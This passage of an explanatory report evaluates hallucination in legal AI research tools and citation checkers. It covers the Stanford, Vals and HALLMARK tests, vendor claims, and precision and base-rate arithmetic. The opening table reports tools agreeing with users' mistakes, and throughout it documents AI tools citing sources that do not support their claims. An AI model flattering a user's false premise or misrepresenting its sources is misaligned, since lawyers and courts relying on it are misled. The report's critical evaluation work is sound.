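| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them, so better search would probably have helped it less than it would have helped Lexis+ AI. The Lexis+ AI results cover only about 34 answers, and the researchers had to infer the causes of the errors because they couldn't see which passages reached the model.

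### What a working link proves

In spring 2024, LexisNexis published a blog post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations", according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). A link that opens proves that the document exists in the publisher's database, but not that it supports the answer.

Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link every answer to Brown v. Board of Education and still satisfy the company's definition. In another of their examples, an answer correctly says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning. The statement is true and the link works, but the case doesn't support the statement. Stanford HAI suggests that such errors may be more harmful than invented cases, because a reader has to open and understand the source to find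 them.

Thomson Reuters now takes a similar view. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) writes for the company that a real case cited for the wrong claim can be more dangerous than a fabricated one. A few years earlier, a Thomson Reuters executive apparently used "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Most vendors have since stopped promising hallucination-free products, according to LLRX.

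### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions, 40 of them copied word for word from existing test materials, and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before running the evaluation. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing questions after seeing which ones a product gets wrong.

Eighty questions covered general research, including bar exam problems. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions that federal appeals courts answer differently. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

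The researchers graded every answer by hand, using these labels:

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| True, and the cited source supports it | Accurate |
| True, but with no source for its key statements | Incomplete |
| A refusal or an irrelevant reply | Incomplete |
| True, but the cited source doesn't support it | Hallucinated |
| Contains a false statement | Hallucinated |

A fourth reviewer graded 48 answers without seeing the first labels and agreed with those labels on 85% of the answers. The last column below is a rough calculation that leaves out the incomplete answers.

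| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% error rate mainly because it rarely gave a full answer. When it did, it was wrong nearly half the time. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it had more chances to make a false statement.

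All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents. But direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess more.

### Objections to the Stanford test

The first version of the results covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and critics objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI searches a library of guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, while the Westlaw tool searches cases and statutes. The narrower library explains many of the incomplete answers.

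Magesh and colleagues respond that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and had advertised Practical Law as helping lawyers give accurate answers in every major practice area. Thomson Reuters granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool in late May 2024. It gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also about twice as many hallucinated ones. The company's objection was therefore reasonable, but the Westlaw results didn't support its claim to avoid hallucinations.

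LexisNexis released a second version of its product after the tests, and the researchers accept that their figures don't cover it. With that release, the company again made a claim about links, writing that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

The questions were also harder than those in a typical day's research. Magesh and colleagues chose them partly because lawyers most need help with difficult questions, and they don't present 17% or 33% as the error rate in ordinary use. They tested whether RAG had solved hallucination, as vendors claimed. The results are convincing for that purpose, but they are poor evidence about the products lawyers can buy now, more than two years later.

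### Eight research systems tested in 2026

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) studied eight systems built for research. Each combined a language model with either BM25 search, which matches keywords, or E5 search, which compares embeddings. The 317 test questions concerned the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French.

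The researchers worked from answers that an automated process had already split into claims small enough to check individually. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim and the average percentage of claims that were hallucinated.

| Search method and model | GDPR: answers | GDPR: claims | Civil code: answers | Civil code: claims |
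|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 30.9 | 2.9 | 15.5 | 4.1 |
| BM25, Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 3.4 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| BM25, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 4.6 | 45.8 | 17.9 |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2 | 5.6 | 22.0 | 4.9 |
| E5, GPT-4 | 20.1 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| E5, Mixtral-8x7B | 21.5 | 4.7 | 13.7 | 4.7 |
| E5, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 9.5 | 32.1 | 11.2 |

On the civil code, changing the search method cut Mixtral's share of faulty answers from 41.1% to 13.7% but raised GPT-5's from 8.3% to 22.0%. Most faulty answers contained only one or two bad claims, though one GPT-5 answer had nine.

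The lowest figure in the range, 8.3%, probably understates that system's errors. It is the share of answers from BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code that had a claim either contradicted or unsupported. Das and colleagues also report a rate that counts only contradicted claims, which for the same system is 16.6%. By the paper's definitions, this second rate can't be higher than the first. Perhaps one rate compares the answer with the retrieved passages and the other with the expert's reference answer. The two could then differ, because a claim can match an irrelevant passage and still be wrong.

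A legal expert wrote 142 more questions, and the researchers tested six of the systems on them. Between 4.2% and 42.3% of the answers contained a hallucinated claim. Das and colleagues conclude that the earlier patterns hold, but the hallucination rate of the best system on the civil code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%. GPT-4 with E5 did best on both bodies of law.

On the expert's GDPR questions, all six systems hallucinated more often when the premise was false than on general research. One false-premise question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't require. The products in the Stanford study had been most accurate on this kind of question, but the graders there gave credit for a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

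None of the eight systems is a commercial product, and even their newest model, GPT-5, is old by now.

### The Vals reports

The evaluation company Vals AI compared AI research assistants with human lawyers in its October 2025 *VLAIR* research report. Law firms supplied 200 questions of the kind their lawyers handle in practice. In July 2025, Vals AI collected answers from three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), from ChatGPT with web search, and from lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

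The score was based 50% on accuracy, 40% on the quality of the cited sources, and 10% on presentation. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for their sources. Access to a legal database seems to have improved the citations more than the answers.

The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products but lost points for short answers that left out parts of the reference answer, so their lower score doesn't mean that they were wrong more often. They did better than the AI products when a question depended on context. One question asked about a "sponsor" who "sells through an unlicensed broker" in California. The lawyers recognised that it was about securities and scored 100%. The AI products either took it for a question about real estate or failed to find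 the right provision, and scored between 3% and 80%.

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). LexisNexis had withdrawn from an earlier Vals report that February, telling Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". That may well be true, but a right to withdraw tends to raise the published average, because companies with poor results have the most reason to use it.

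Vals AI has since tested newer models on law, though not as research products. In its *Immigration Bench*, updated in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 75.44% on 262 expert-written questions.

### Vendors' own benchmarks

Harvey publishes several useful benchmarks, but it also sells legal AI. *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores on Harvey's original test rose from about 60% at the time of GPT-4o to 90% with GPT-5 and its contemporaries. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) then presented a harder set of questions on American case law. Harvey chose problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search, so a low score on them is weak evidence of how a model performs in everyday research.

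In a Thomson Reuters benchmark of its research product, CoCounsel Legal, lawyers reviewed the product's work on 50 tasks that would each take a person about six hours. Alexander reports that they preferred it to the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. The company's graders also record whether each source supports the claim attached to it, but Alexander gives no figures for this, which a buyer would most want to know.

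### Why the percentages can't be compared

The tests behind these figures measure different things, so the figures don't show that hallucination fell from 33% in 2024 to 8% in 2026.

| Test | What gets a score | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | The whole answer | Any false statement or misused source |
| Das and colleagues | The whole answer, and each claim in it | Contradicted or unsupported claims |
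| Vals AI | The answer, with partial credit | Errors, omissions, weak sources and poor presentation |

The unit matters because a long answer has more chances to contain an error. In Das and colleagues' GDPR test, GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per answer, of which 1.5% were hallucinated. If errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)^18 ≈ 24%

which is close to the 20.1% they found. Mixtral with E5 made only six claims per answer, 4.7% of them hallucinated, and had almost the same share of faulty answers, at 21.5%. By one measure the two systems are equally reliable, and by the other GPT-5 is three times better. A lawyer who wants to use an answer without editing it should care about the first measure, while one who checks every sentence should care about the second.

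Harvey's newer benchmark for agents can give a low score to work that is mostly right. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) counts a task as passed only if the work meets every criterion, and reports that the best model in July 2026 passed 14.2% of tasks. If each task had 50 independent criteria and a model met each one 96% of the time, it would pass only about 13% of tasks.

The tests also differ in how they treat missing support, which is usually less serious than a contradiction. When ChatGPT failed to find a document and answered from memory, Vals AI sometimes gave it partial credit. Magesh and colleagues would have labelled such an answer incomplete if it was correct but cited nothing, while Das and colleagues would probably have counted its claims as hallucinated.

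The choice of questions also affects the result. Statutes such as the GDPR are a small, fixed body of text, while American case law is vast and often contradictory. A fair comparison would ask every product the same questions in the same month and grade all the answers by the same rules.

### Asking the same question again

Some methods look for hallucinations without consulting outside sources. Das and colleagues cite SelfCheckGPT, which asks a model for several answers to the same question and measures how well they agree. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it has learned well, while details it makes up vary. If five answers give five different years for a court decision, at least four are wrong.

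Agreement among repeated answers is much weaker evidence. If the model learned a common misconception in training, it may repeat it every time. A research assistant may also fetch the same documents for each attempt, so if the search keeps returning an overruled case, five answers can agree on the old rule. The answers can also agree on an error if the model accepts a false premise in the question.

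Suppose a tool gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. When asked again, it gives a different wrong answer to 12 of them and repeats the same wrong answer to the other eight. Comparing its repeated answers could catch the 12 errors, but would approve the other eight. Asking a different model would catch some of those eight, unless it had learned the same misconception or received the same documents.

Repeating a question to check an assistant's answer can also raise false alarms. Many cases may support a settled rule, so the assistant could cite a different valid one each time. A checker that compared only the citations would treat this as disagreement, even though every answer was correct.

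## Commercial citation checkers and their makers' evidence

Unlike methods that compare a model's repeated answers, citation checkers bring in new evidence by comparing a document with outside sources. *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's 2026 survey for the ABA Journal, describes seven such products for lawyers. Some are free, and one starts at $19.99 per document. They combine the existence, quotation and support checks in different ways, and their makers publish very little about how often the results are wrong.

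### How the products combine the checks

LawDroid's CiteCheck AI looks up citations in CourtListener to check that the cases exist, but it does not check whether the brief describes them accurately. It first extracts the citations from the uploaded brief using OpenAI's models and Google's text-recognition software, so it never checks a citation that the models miss. When LawSites uploaded the brief from Mata v. Avianca, the tool flagged all the invented cases in about 50 seconds.

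RealityCheck, from the legal editing company BriefCatch, adds AI analysis to the lookup. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* describes two layers. One checks the volume, court and case name against legal databases without AI. In the other, a model looks for the quoted words in the opinion and judges whether the case supports the proposition. BriefCatch's *RealityCheck* lists errors that the product can catch, including quotations cited to the wrong page, dissents presented as the court's holding, and misused signals such as *but see*. The list doesn't include detection rates, and wrong pages were among the hardest errors for the models in the Princeton and Bloomberg tests.

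RealityCheck gives each citation one of four verdicts: Correct, Caution, Incorrect or Not Verifiable. BriefCatch's *Verify*, a help page, shows a citation marked Not Verifiable because of a temporary fault in fetching the source. The user sees a message that the citation itself wasn't the problem and a suggestion to run the check again, which is much better than a bare "not found".

Clearbrief's Cite Check Report works inside Microsoft Word and also covers citations to evidence, which most of its competitors leave out. It scores how similar each sentence is to the cited source and flags low scores. It uses case databases from LexisNexis, Fastcase and vLex, and matches Westlaw numbers to the cases in them. If it can't display a case, the user can upload a PDF. Staff can record how they dealt with each flagged problem, including why they ignored a warning, and the partner who signs the brief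 gets the notes in a PDF, according to LawSites.

Clearbrief advertises "100% certainty" for its checks on the grounds that they don't use generative AI and so can't hallucinate. A program that writes no text can't invent a case, but it can still score a citation wrongly. Clearbrief's method is patented and may be better than the similarity measures that Baral and Frias tested, which gave high scores to sentences whose meaning had been reversed. If it has the same weakness, it would give a high score to a sentence that states the opposite of a case's holding, and staff would get no warning.

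Filevine's brief auditor puts its results in a chart with four columns: the proposition, the citation, what the system found in the opinion, and a status such as "verified", "ambiguous" or "wrong case name". Ambrogi saw it check a brief that said the Eleventh Circuit had held "100% healed" policies unlawful under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The tool found the phrase only in the plaintiff's request to return to full duty, not in a ruling by the court. A lawyer can confirm a finding like that in a minute by opening the case.

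Mellea-LRC is free, open-source software that two master's students at Georgia Tech built with a donation from IBM. It uses IBM's Mellea framework, in which a programmer writes rules for a model's output as ordinary code, and the software reruns the model until its output follows them. For example, a rule could require a verdict on every citation, which would prevent some of the unfinished checks that GPT-5 produced in the Princeton test, but it couldn't ensure that the verdicts were right. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that Mellea works with small models that run on a laptop, so a firm could probably check a confidential draft without sending it to another company.

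The table shows what the makers claim. A dash means that the product's description doesn't mention the item.

| Product | Errors it looks for | Database | Statutes | Record evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteCheck AI | Invented cases, wrong names | CourtListener | No | No |
| RealityCheck | Invented cases, wrong names, wrong pages, false quotations, misdescribed holdings | Case-law databases, not named | Federal | – |
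| Cite Check Report | Missing sources, false quotations, weak support, bad formatting | LexisNexis, Fastcase, vLex | – | Yes |
| Filevine's brief auditor | Invented cases, wrong names, false quotations, misdescribed holdings | CourtListener, plus licensed citations and page numbers | Not yet | – |
| Mellea-LRC | Invented cases, lack of support | – | No | No |

### What LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters offer

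The two big publishers can check citations against their own databases, which avoids most of the gaps in CourtListener. In May, LexisNexis (2026) announced Shepard's Verify Trust Markers, which finds the citations in a draft, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and checks whether each authority "exists and is retrievable". LawSites' *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) inferred from this wording that the feature can't determine whether a case supports the proposition it is cited for.

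On a later product page, LexisNexis says that Shepard's Verify also flags "unsupported statements". That could mean statements that the cited case doesn't support, or statements with no citation. The difference matters because LexisNexis (2025) had warned about real cases cited with misdescribed holdings or made-up quotations, and checking that a case exists catches neither problem. To find out whether the cases are still good law, a lawyer can run Shepard's on every citation in an uploaded document. *Shepardize the Citations in an Uploaded Document* (Watson, 2024) describes this function for the company's earlier Lexis+ AI product.

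Thomson Reuters has one tool for checking its own AI's research and others for checking briefs. Colbert's *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (2026) describes a Verify function that shows each assertion in an AI research report next to passages from the sources for the lawyer to compare. In Canada, the function also flags places where support may be lacking, according to Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal* (2026).

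Thomson Reuters offers Litigation Document Analyzer for checking briefs. The company's *Analyze briefs and memos with Litigation Document Analyzer* describes separate tabs for citation problems and negative KeyCite treatment, and for quotations out of context and possible misstatements of law. An edition for judges accepts up to six documents from one dispute and lists relevant cases that both sides left out. According to Thomson Reuters, Westlaw Advantage includes the Analyzer, which reviews the whole document, while Westlaw Precision has Quick Check, which looks for mischaracterised quotations. A lawyer who ran a brief through Westlaw may have used either tool. Neither publisher gives error rates in these descriptions.

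### Filevine's test on 68 filings

Filevine has published more about its checker's performance than the other makers. *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* describes how the company's legal research team began with 1,314 matters in which a judge had identified problems linked to admitted or suspected AI use. (LOIS is the platform that contains the brief auditor.) The team kept only federal filings by lawyers, which left 103. It then dropped 12 with sealed or inaccessible documents, 14 that it couldn't find, and 9 in which the judge had found no AI hallucination, usually just a misquotation or an accidental misattribution.

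The team ran the remaining 68 filings, which had 2,073 citations, through LOIS with the same prompt and compared the results with the judges' orders. It blocked web searches so that LOIS couldn't find news about the sanctions.

| Result | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 61.8% | 1,281 |
| Flagged for a lawyer to review | 38.2% | 792 |
| Severe (included in the flagged citations) | 8.4% | 174 |

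These figures show how often the tool raises a flag, but not how often its flags are correct. Filevine's totals could come from a precise tool or a much less precise one. If all 792 flags point to real errors, precision is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero. If only the 174 severe flags are correct and the tool missed nothing, precision is 22%, and the tool wrongly flagged 618 of 1,899 good citations, or about 33%.

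Filevine tested no clean filings, which would have helped to settle this because any flag in them would be a false alarm. Lawyers could also have labelled all 2,073 citations without seeing the tool's results, since even a faulty brief contains many correct citations. But the only independent labels came from judges' orders, which often named just some of the errors or described them in general terms. Recall is unknown for the same reason. If 100 of the "verified" citations were wrong, recall in the second example would fall from 100% to 64%. Filevine acknowledges that it can't give false-positive or false-negative rates and leaves them for future work.

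The company also points out that every filing had at least one flag, which is almost no evidence of accuracy when the tool flags so many citations. The filings averaged about 30 citations each. If a program flagged 38% of citations at random, fewer than one in a million filings of that length would have no flags.

The comparison with the judges' orders is stronger evidence. Filevine says that LOIS caught the same defect wherever a court had identified an offending citation. Random flags would have caught only about 38% of those defects, so if the tool caught them all, it is good at finding the kind of error that judges notice. But the company doesn't say how many citations the judges had named, and the tool may not do as well on the subtler errors that courts often miss.

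The company's publicity goes further than its study. In a press release, Filevine (2026) said that its team had "confirmed 174 severe errors" that the lawyers who filed the briefs had missed. In the study, LOIS assigned the "severe" rating, and Filevine doesn't describe anyone confirming all 174. Filevine also says in the study that some of the flagged items were not confirmed hallucinations.

One of the study's main examples is a misquoted statute. In Nai v. National Asset Mortgage, a lawyer had inserted the word "first" into the time limit for lawsuits under a federal mortgage law. The added word would have barred claims for two tax years. Filevine says LOIS can flag this kind of error, but doesn't say that it flagged this one. According to Ambrogi, the tool's collection has no statutes yet. LOIS might still have caught the error from an opinion that quotes the statute, but a lawyer couldn't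 rely on that.

The press release also mentions a test of Filevine's citator on 14 holdings that later opinions had undermined without citing them. LOIS found all 14, and KeyCite and Shepard's found none. Traditional citators follow citations, so they had almost no chance of finding these holdings, and the result doesn't show that Filevine's citator is better overall.

### Tests by BriefCatch, Georgia Tech and AI Seer

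BriefCatch tested RealityCheck on the brief in Fletcher v. Experian, which the Fifth Circuit had criticised in February 2026 for quotations, citations and assertions that the cases didn't support. According to IT Brief UK, BriefCatch says the tool found every error the court had listed and seven more. The match with the court's list is encouraging because the judges compiled it independently, but BriefCatch chose the brief knowing what was wrong with it. The seven extra findings could be errors that the court missed or chose not to mention, or they could be false alarms. An independent lawyer could check them in an afternoon. Even then, one brief is very little evidence about a product that has to work on thousands.

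BriefCatch's founder also gave a writer for Above the Law early access to the tool. The writer was impressed by its results on a brief from the law firm Gordon Rees, but the firm had already admitted that the brief contained hallucinations, and the article gives no counts.

The Georgia Tech team ran Mellea-LRC on 26 public court filings, all containing falsified citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The university's announcement gives no accuracy figures. The sample had no clean filings, so it would be hard to measure false alarms on ordinary briefs. But the team has released the code and a test dataset, so other researchers can run the tool and add clean documents. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial product whose code and test data are private.

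AI Seer, which makes a fact-checking product called Facticity, announced in October 2026 that its citation checker had classified 88 of 90 test items correctly. The items came from real federal court opinions. Even if they were a fair sample, the checker's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 92% and 99%. Readers also can't infer much about recall from overall accuracy unless they know how many citations were faulty. If only ten of the 90 items were faulty and the tool missed two of them, its accuracy would still be 98%, but its recall would be 80%.

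### What an independent test would need

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of commercial citation checkers. Black advises buyers to ask about accuracy and databases, but did not test the products. Ambrogi tried CiteCheck AI on two filings, and had not tried Filevine's tool when he wrote about it. The closest evidence comes from Magesh and colleagues, who tested research assistants, and Liu and colleagues, who tested AI models with search tools.

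Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies could use LePhantomCite to audit checkers before buying them. Unlike the makers' tests, it includes excerpts without planted errors and gives separate results for each type of error. But most of its errors are artificial, and the researchers recommend adding natural ones. An auditor could have current models draft briefs and collect their mistakes. The auditor should keep these briefs private until the test is over, because a company could tune its product on a public benchmark.

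The clean documents also need careful checking. Old briefs are a good source because no chatbot helped write them, but they contain human errors like the ones GPT-5 found in the Princeton test, and these must be listed in the answer key.

At least two lawyers with no stake in the product should label every citation before seeing any tool's output, and a third should settle disagreements. This would be expensive, since at ten minutes per citation, two lawyers would need nearly 700 hours between them to label Filevine's sample. Labeling a random selection from each filing would be cheaper, but the selection should include both citations that the tools had passed and ones they had flagged.

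The test needs enough errors of each type, because a single overall score would hide the differences that matter most to a lawyer. To measure a recall of around 80% to within ten percentage points, an auditor needs about 60 examples of each type, or 360 errors for the five types in LePhantomCite plus overturned cases. If one citation in 20 is faulty in ordinary briefs, the auditor would have to check at least 7,200 citations to find that many, so it makes sense to plant some of the errors.

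The auditor also has to decide beforehand which verdicts count as a flag. In Filevine's study, the flag rate is 38.2% if every warning counts and 8.4% if only the severe ones do. For RealityCheck, the auditor would need to decide how to count "Caution" and "Not Verifiable". The auditor should report "Not Verifiable" separately, since a tool could otherwise appear more accurate by returning that verdict for difficult citations.

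Test results should include the test date and the product's version, database and settings. The description of Shepard's Verify became broader within months of its launch, and Filevine plans to add statutes to its collection. The prompt can also change what a result means. Filevine warns that with the wrong prompt, LOIS may mark a citation as "verified" after confirming only that the case is real, leaving the lawyer to check the explanatory parenthetical. An auditor should therefore run every product with the settings an ordinary customer would use, and publish the results even if a company wants to withdraw.

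## What a warning or a clean report from a checker means

Even if an independent test established exactly how often a product catches errors and how often it flags good citations, a lawyer would also need to know what share of citations are wrong in similar documents to judge how likely a warning is to be correct. When nearly all the citations are good, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false warnings than true ones.

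### Precision and the base rate

Precision depends on recall R, the false-positive rate F and the base rate b, the share of citations that are wrong before any checking:

precision = (R × b) / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

R × b is the share of all citations that are wrong and get a flag, and F × (1 − b) is the share that are good and get one anyway. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags. The same relation is easier to use as odds:

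true flags / false flags = (R / F) × b / (1 − b)

A warning from a tool with R / F = 2 doubles the odds that a citation is wrong. If the odds were 1 to 49 before the check, they are still only 2 to 49 after the warning. At any given base rate, the tool with the higher R / F also has the higher precision.

### The HALLMARK tests

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured both rates for a wide range of checkers. Its benchmark, released in July 2026 and revised since, contains 2,526 bibliography entries, mostly for machine-learning papers. Of these, 1,036 are correct and 1,490 have errors of 14 types, such as an invented conference, the wrong authors, or a title that is off by one word ("Attention Is All You Want"). Most of the faulty entries are artificial, and only 108 come from published papers. The benchmark covers bibliographic details and doesn't test whether a paper supports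 the claim it is cited for.

The main results cover 1,119 of the entries. Twelve language models judged them from memory, and a simple program looked up each entry's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. The false-positive rate, the share of good entries wrongly flagged, ranged from 0.043 for the DOI program to 0.702 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

With up to five database lookups per entry, GPT-5.1 caught more of the faulty entries (recall rose from 0.837 to 0.967) but also wrongly flagged more of the correct ones (its false-positive rate rose from 0.411 to 0.478). Kim and colleagues found that the model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no record of it. To isolate the effect of this, they queried three databases with an ordinary program. Flagging every entry that any database lacked gave a false-positive rate of 0.729. Flagging only entries that all three lacked cut the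 rate to 0.049, but recall fell from 0.835 to 0.251, because a real paper cited with the wrong authors or venue still turns up in a title search.

The best results came from a two-stage cascade. A program called bibtex-updater compared each entry with several databases, looking for contradictions as well as missing records. It settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make its own lookups. If entries that neither stage could settle count as errors, the cascade had a recall of 0.990 and a false-positive rate of 0.037.

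These figures are an upper bound because one of the benchmark's creators also wrote bibtex-updater, and the two projects were developed together. The benchmark includes correct entries only if databases can confirm them, which favours any tool that searches databases.

### A thousand references, 20 of them fabricated

Suppose 20 of 1,000 references are fabricated, a base rate of 2%. If each checker performs as it did on HALLMARK, the results are roughly as follows.

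| Checker | True flags | False flags | Precision | Fabrications missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 20 | 36 | 35% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 10 | 49 | 16% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 18 | 151 | 11% | 2 |
| DOI lookup only | 4 | 42 | 9% | 16 |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 17 | 403 | 4% | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 with lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 18 | 688 | 3% | 2 |

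Even with the cascade, nearly two in three warnings are false, and with GPT-5.1 and its lookups, about 24 in 25 are false. The lookups didn't change GPT-5.1's precision, and they added about 25 false flags for each extra fabrication they caught. The DOI program rarely flags a good reference but misses 16 of the 20 fabrications, so a low false-positive rate isn't enough either.

The cascade's 35% precision would also be lower on other sets of references. On a held-out set of 831 entries, its false-positive rate was 0.058, which would lower precision to about 26%. On biomedical references, where bibtex-updater can confirm far fewer entries, the rate was 0.189, and precision would be about 10%.

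A checker's results can also change while the model's name stays the same. With the same prompt and settings, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of good entries in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. It also caught a larger share of the bad entries in September, but if 2% of entries were bad, the share of its warnings that were correct would have fallen from about 18% to 11%.

Lookups don't have to increase false alarms. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 3,356 citations from real papers. Working from memory, the model caught 120 of the 467 faulty citations and wrongly flagged 54 good ones. Inside the paper's system, which searches databases and doesn't treat a missing detail as a contradiction, it caught 378 and again wrongly flagged 54. At those rates, if 2% of citations were faulty, about 47% of the system's warnings would be correct. The test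 set differs from HALLMARK, so this doesn't prove that the system beats the cascade, but how a tool interprets a failed search matters at least as much as whether it can search.

### How common errors really are

A 2% base rate is an assumption, and it may be much too high for published work. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references in 50 recent survey papers on language models and found that 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated. At that rate, the cascade would produce about 13 true flags and 333 false ones.

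An earlier version of the same study had put the share of untraceable citations at 17%. The software had read the references from PDF files and garbled many of them. None of the 939 citations it had labeled phantoms was fabricated. In the corrected study, the automatic checks put 49 references in the categories that suggested fabrication, but only five were fabricated. The other eight fabrications resembled real papers closely enough to get a milder label.

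Fabrications also cluster. Eleven of the 13 that İlter found were in two papers. One of them had seven among its 336 references, a rate of about 2%, which is roughly 15 times the average. One confirmed fabrication is therefore a good reason to check the rest of the document by hand.

Legal benchmarks have the opposite problem, because their designers plant many errors. In LePhantomCite, the Princeton test set, about a quarter of the citations are faulty. If only 2% were faulty, and false flags grew in proportion to the number of good citations, precision would fall from 40.8% to about 4% for the GPT-5 agent and from 76.1% to about 17% for Claude Code. These estimates are rough because the benchmark scores passages of text rather than whole citations. A brief drafted by a chatbot would have a higher share of faulty citations, so warnings about it would deserve more trust.

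### What a clean report leaves behind

Suppose a brief contains two wrong pincites and the checker catches 60% of such errors, about what GPT-5.4 managed on court opinions in Verma's test. If it catches or misses each one independently, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

The chance that the checker misses both is 0.4² = 16%. In 48% of cases, it catches exactly one. The lawyer corrects that page, runs the checker again, and may get a clean report on a brief that still has a wrong page.

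The base rate matters here too, because nobody knows beforehand how many errors a brief contains. Suppose a brief has 30 pincites, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. Before checking, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. If the checker misses 40% of errors and the lawyer fixes everything it flags, each pincite still has a 2% chance of being wrong. The check is well worth running, but after the clean report that follows, the chance that at least one pincite is wrong is still 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

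A checker's misses are often not independent, because one cause can hide several errors. If both wrong pincites are to the same opinion and the checker's copy has no page numbers, the checker will miss both. An agent that runs out of steps can leave many citations in a row unchecked. In the extreme case, where the checker always catches both errors or neither, the chance that at least one escapes falls from 64% to 40%, but the chance that both escape rises from 16% to 40%.

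### Running a second checker

Two checkers that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated, but only 60% if they missed the same errors.

The HALLMARK results fall between these extremes. Qwen3-235B missed about 85 of the 606 faulty entries, and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed about 54. If the misses were unrelated, the models would have had about eight in common, but they had 30. Adding the second model still helped, though much less than if the misses had been unrelated. Anyone who acted on both models' flags would also have had to deal with both models' false alarms.

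Voting didn't solve the problem. When at least seven of the 12 models had to agree on a flag, recall was 0.779 and the false-positive rate was 0.191, both worse than Claude Opus 4.7 alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

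*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' errors overlap more when both models are accurate or both come from the same developer. Two leading models from one company are therefore probably a poor pair of checkers.

A second check should add more if it works differently from the first. On HALLMARK, bibtex-updater caught 98.5% of the entries with swapped authors, while GPT-5.1 caught 44.8%. GPT-5.1 caught all the entries with invented conferences or journals, while bibtex-updater caught 43.6%. But when Kim and colleagues put bibtex-updater's findings in GPT-5.1's prompt and used the model's answer as the final decision, it caught only 47.8% of the swapped authors, because it dismissed many of the mismatches bibtex-updater had found. Showing the lawyer both sets of findings is safer than letting one model reject the other tool's findings.

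### "Could not verify"

Some checkers, including RealityCheck, can also abstain, which means they report that they could not verify a citation. Abstaining is often the right answer, but a checker's scores then depend on how one counts abstentions. Bibtex-updater, for example, abstained on 154 of the 1,119 entries, or 14%.

| Treatment of "could not verify" | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
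|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 99.2% | 5.6% | 25% |
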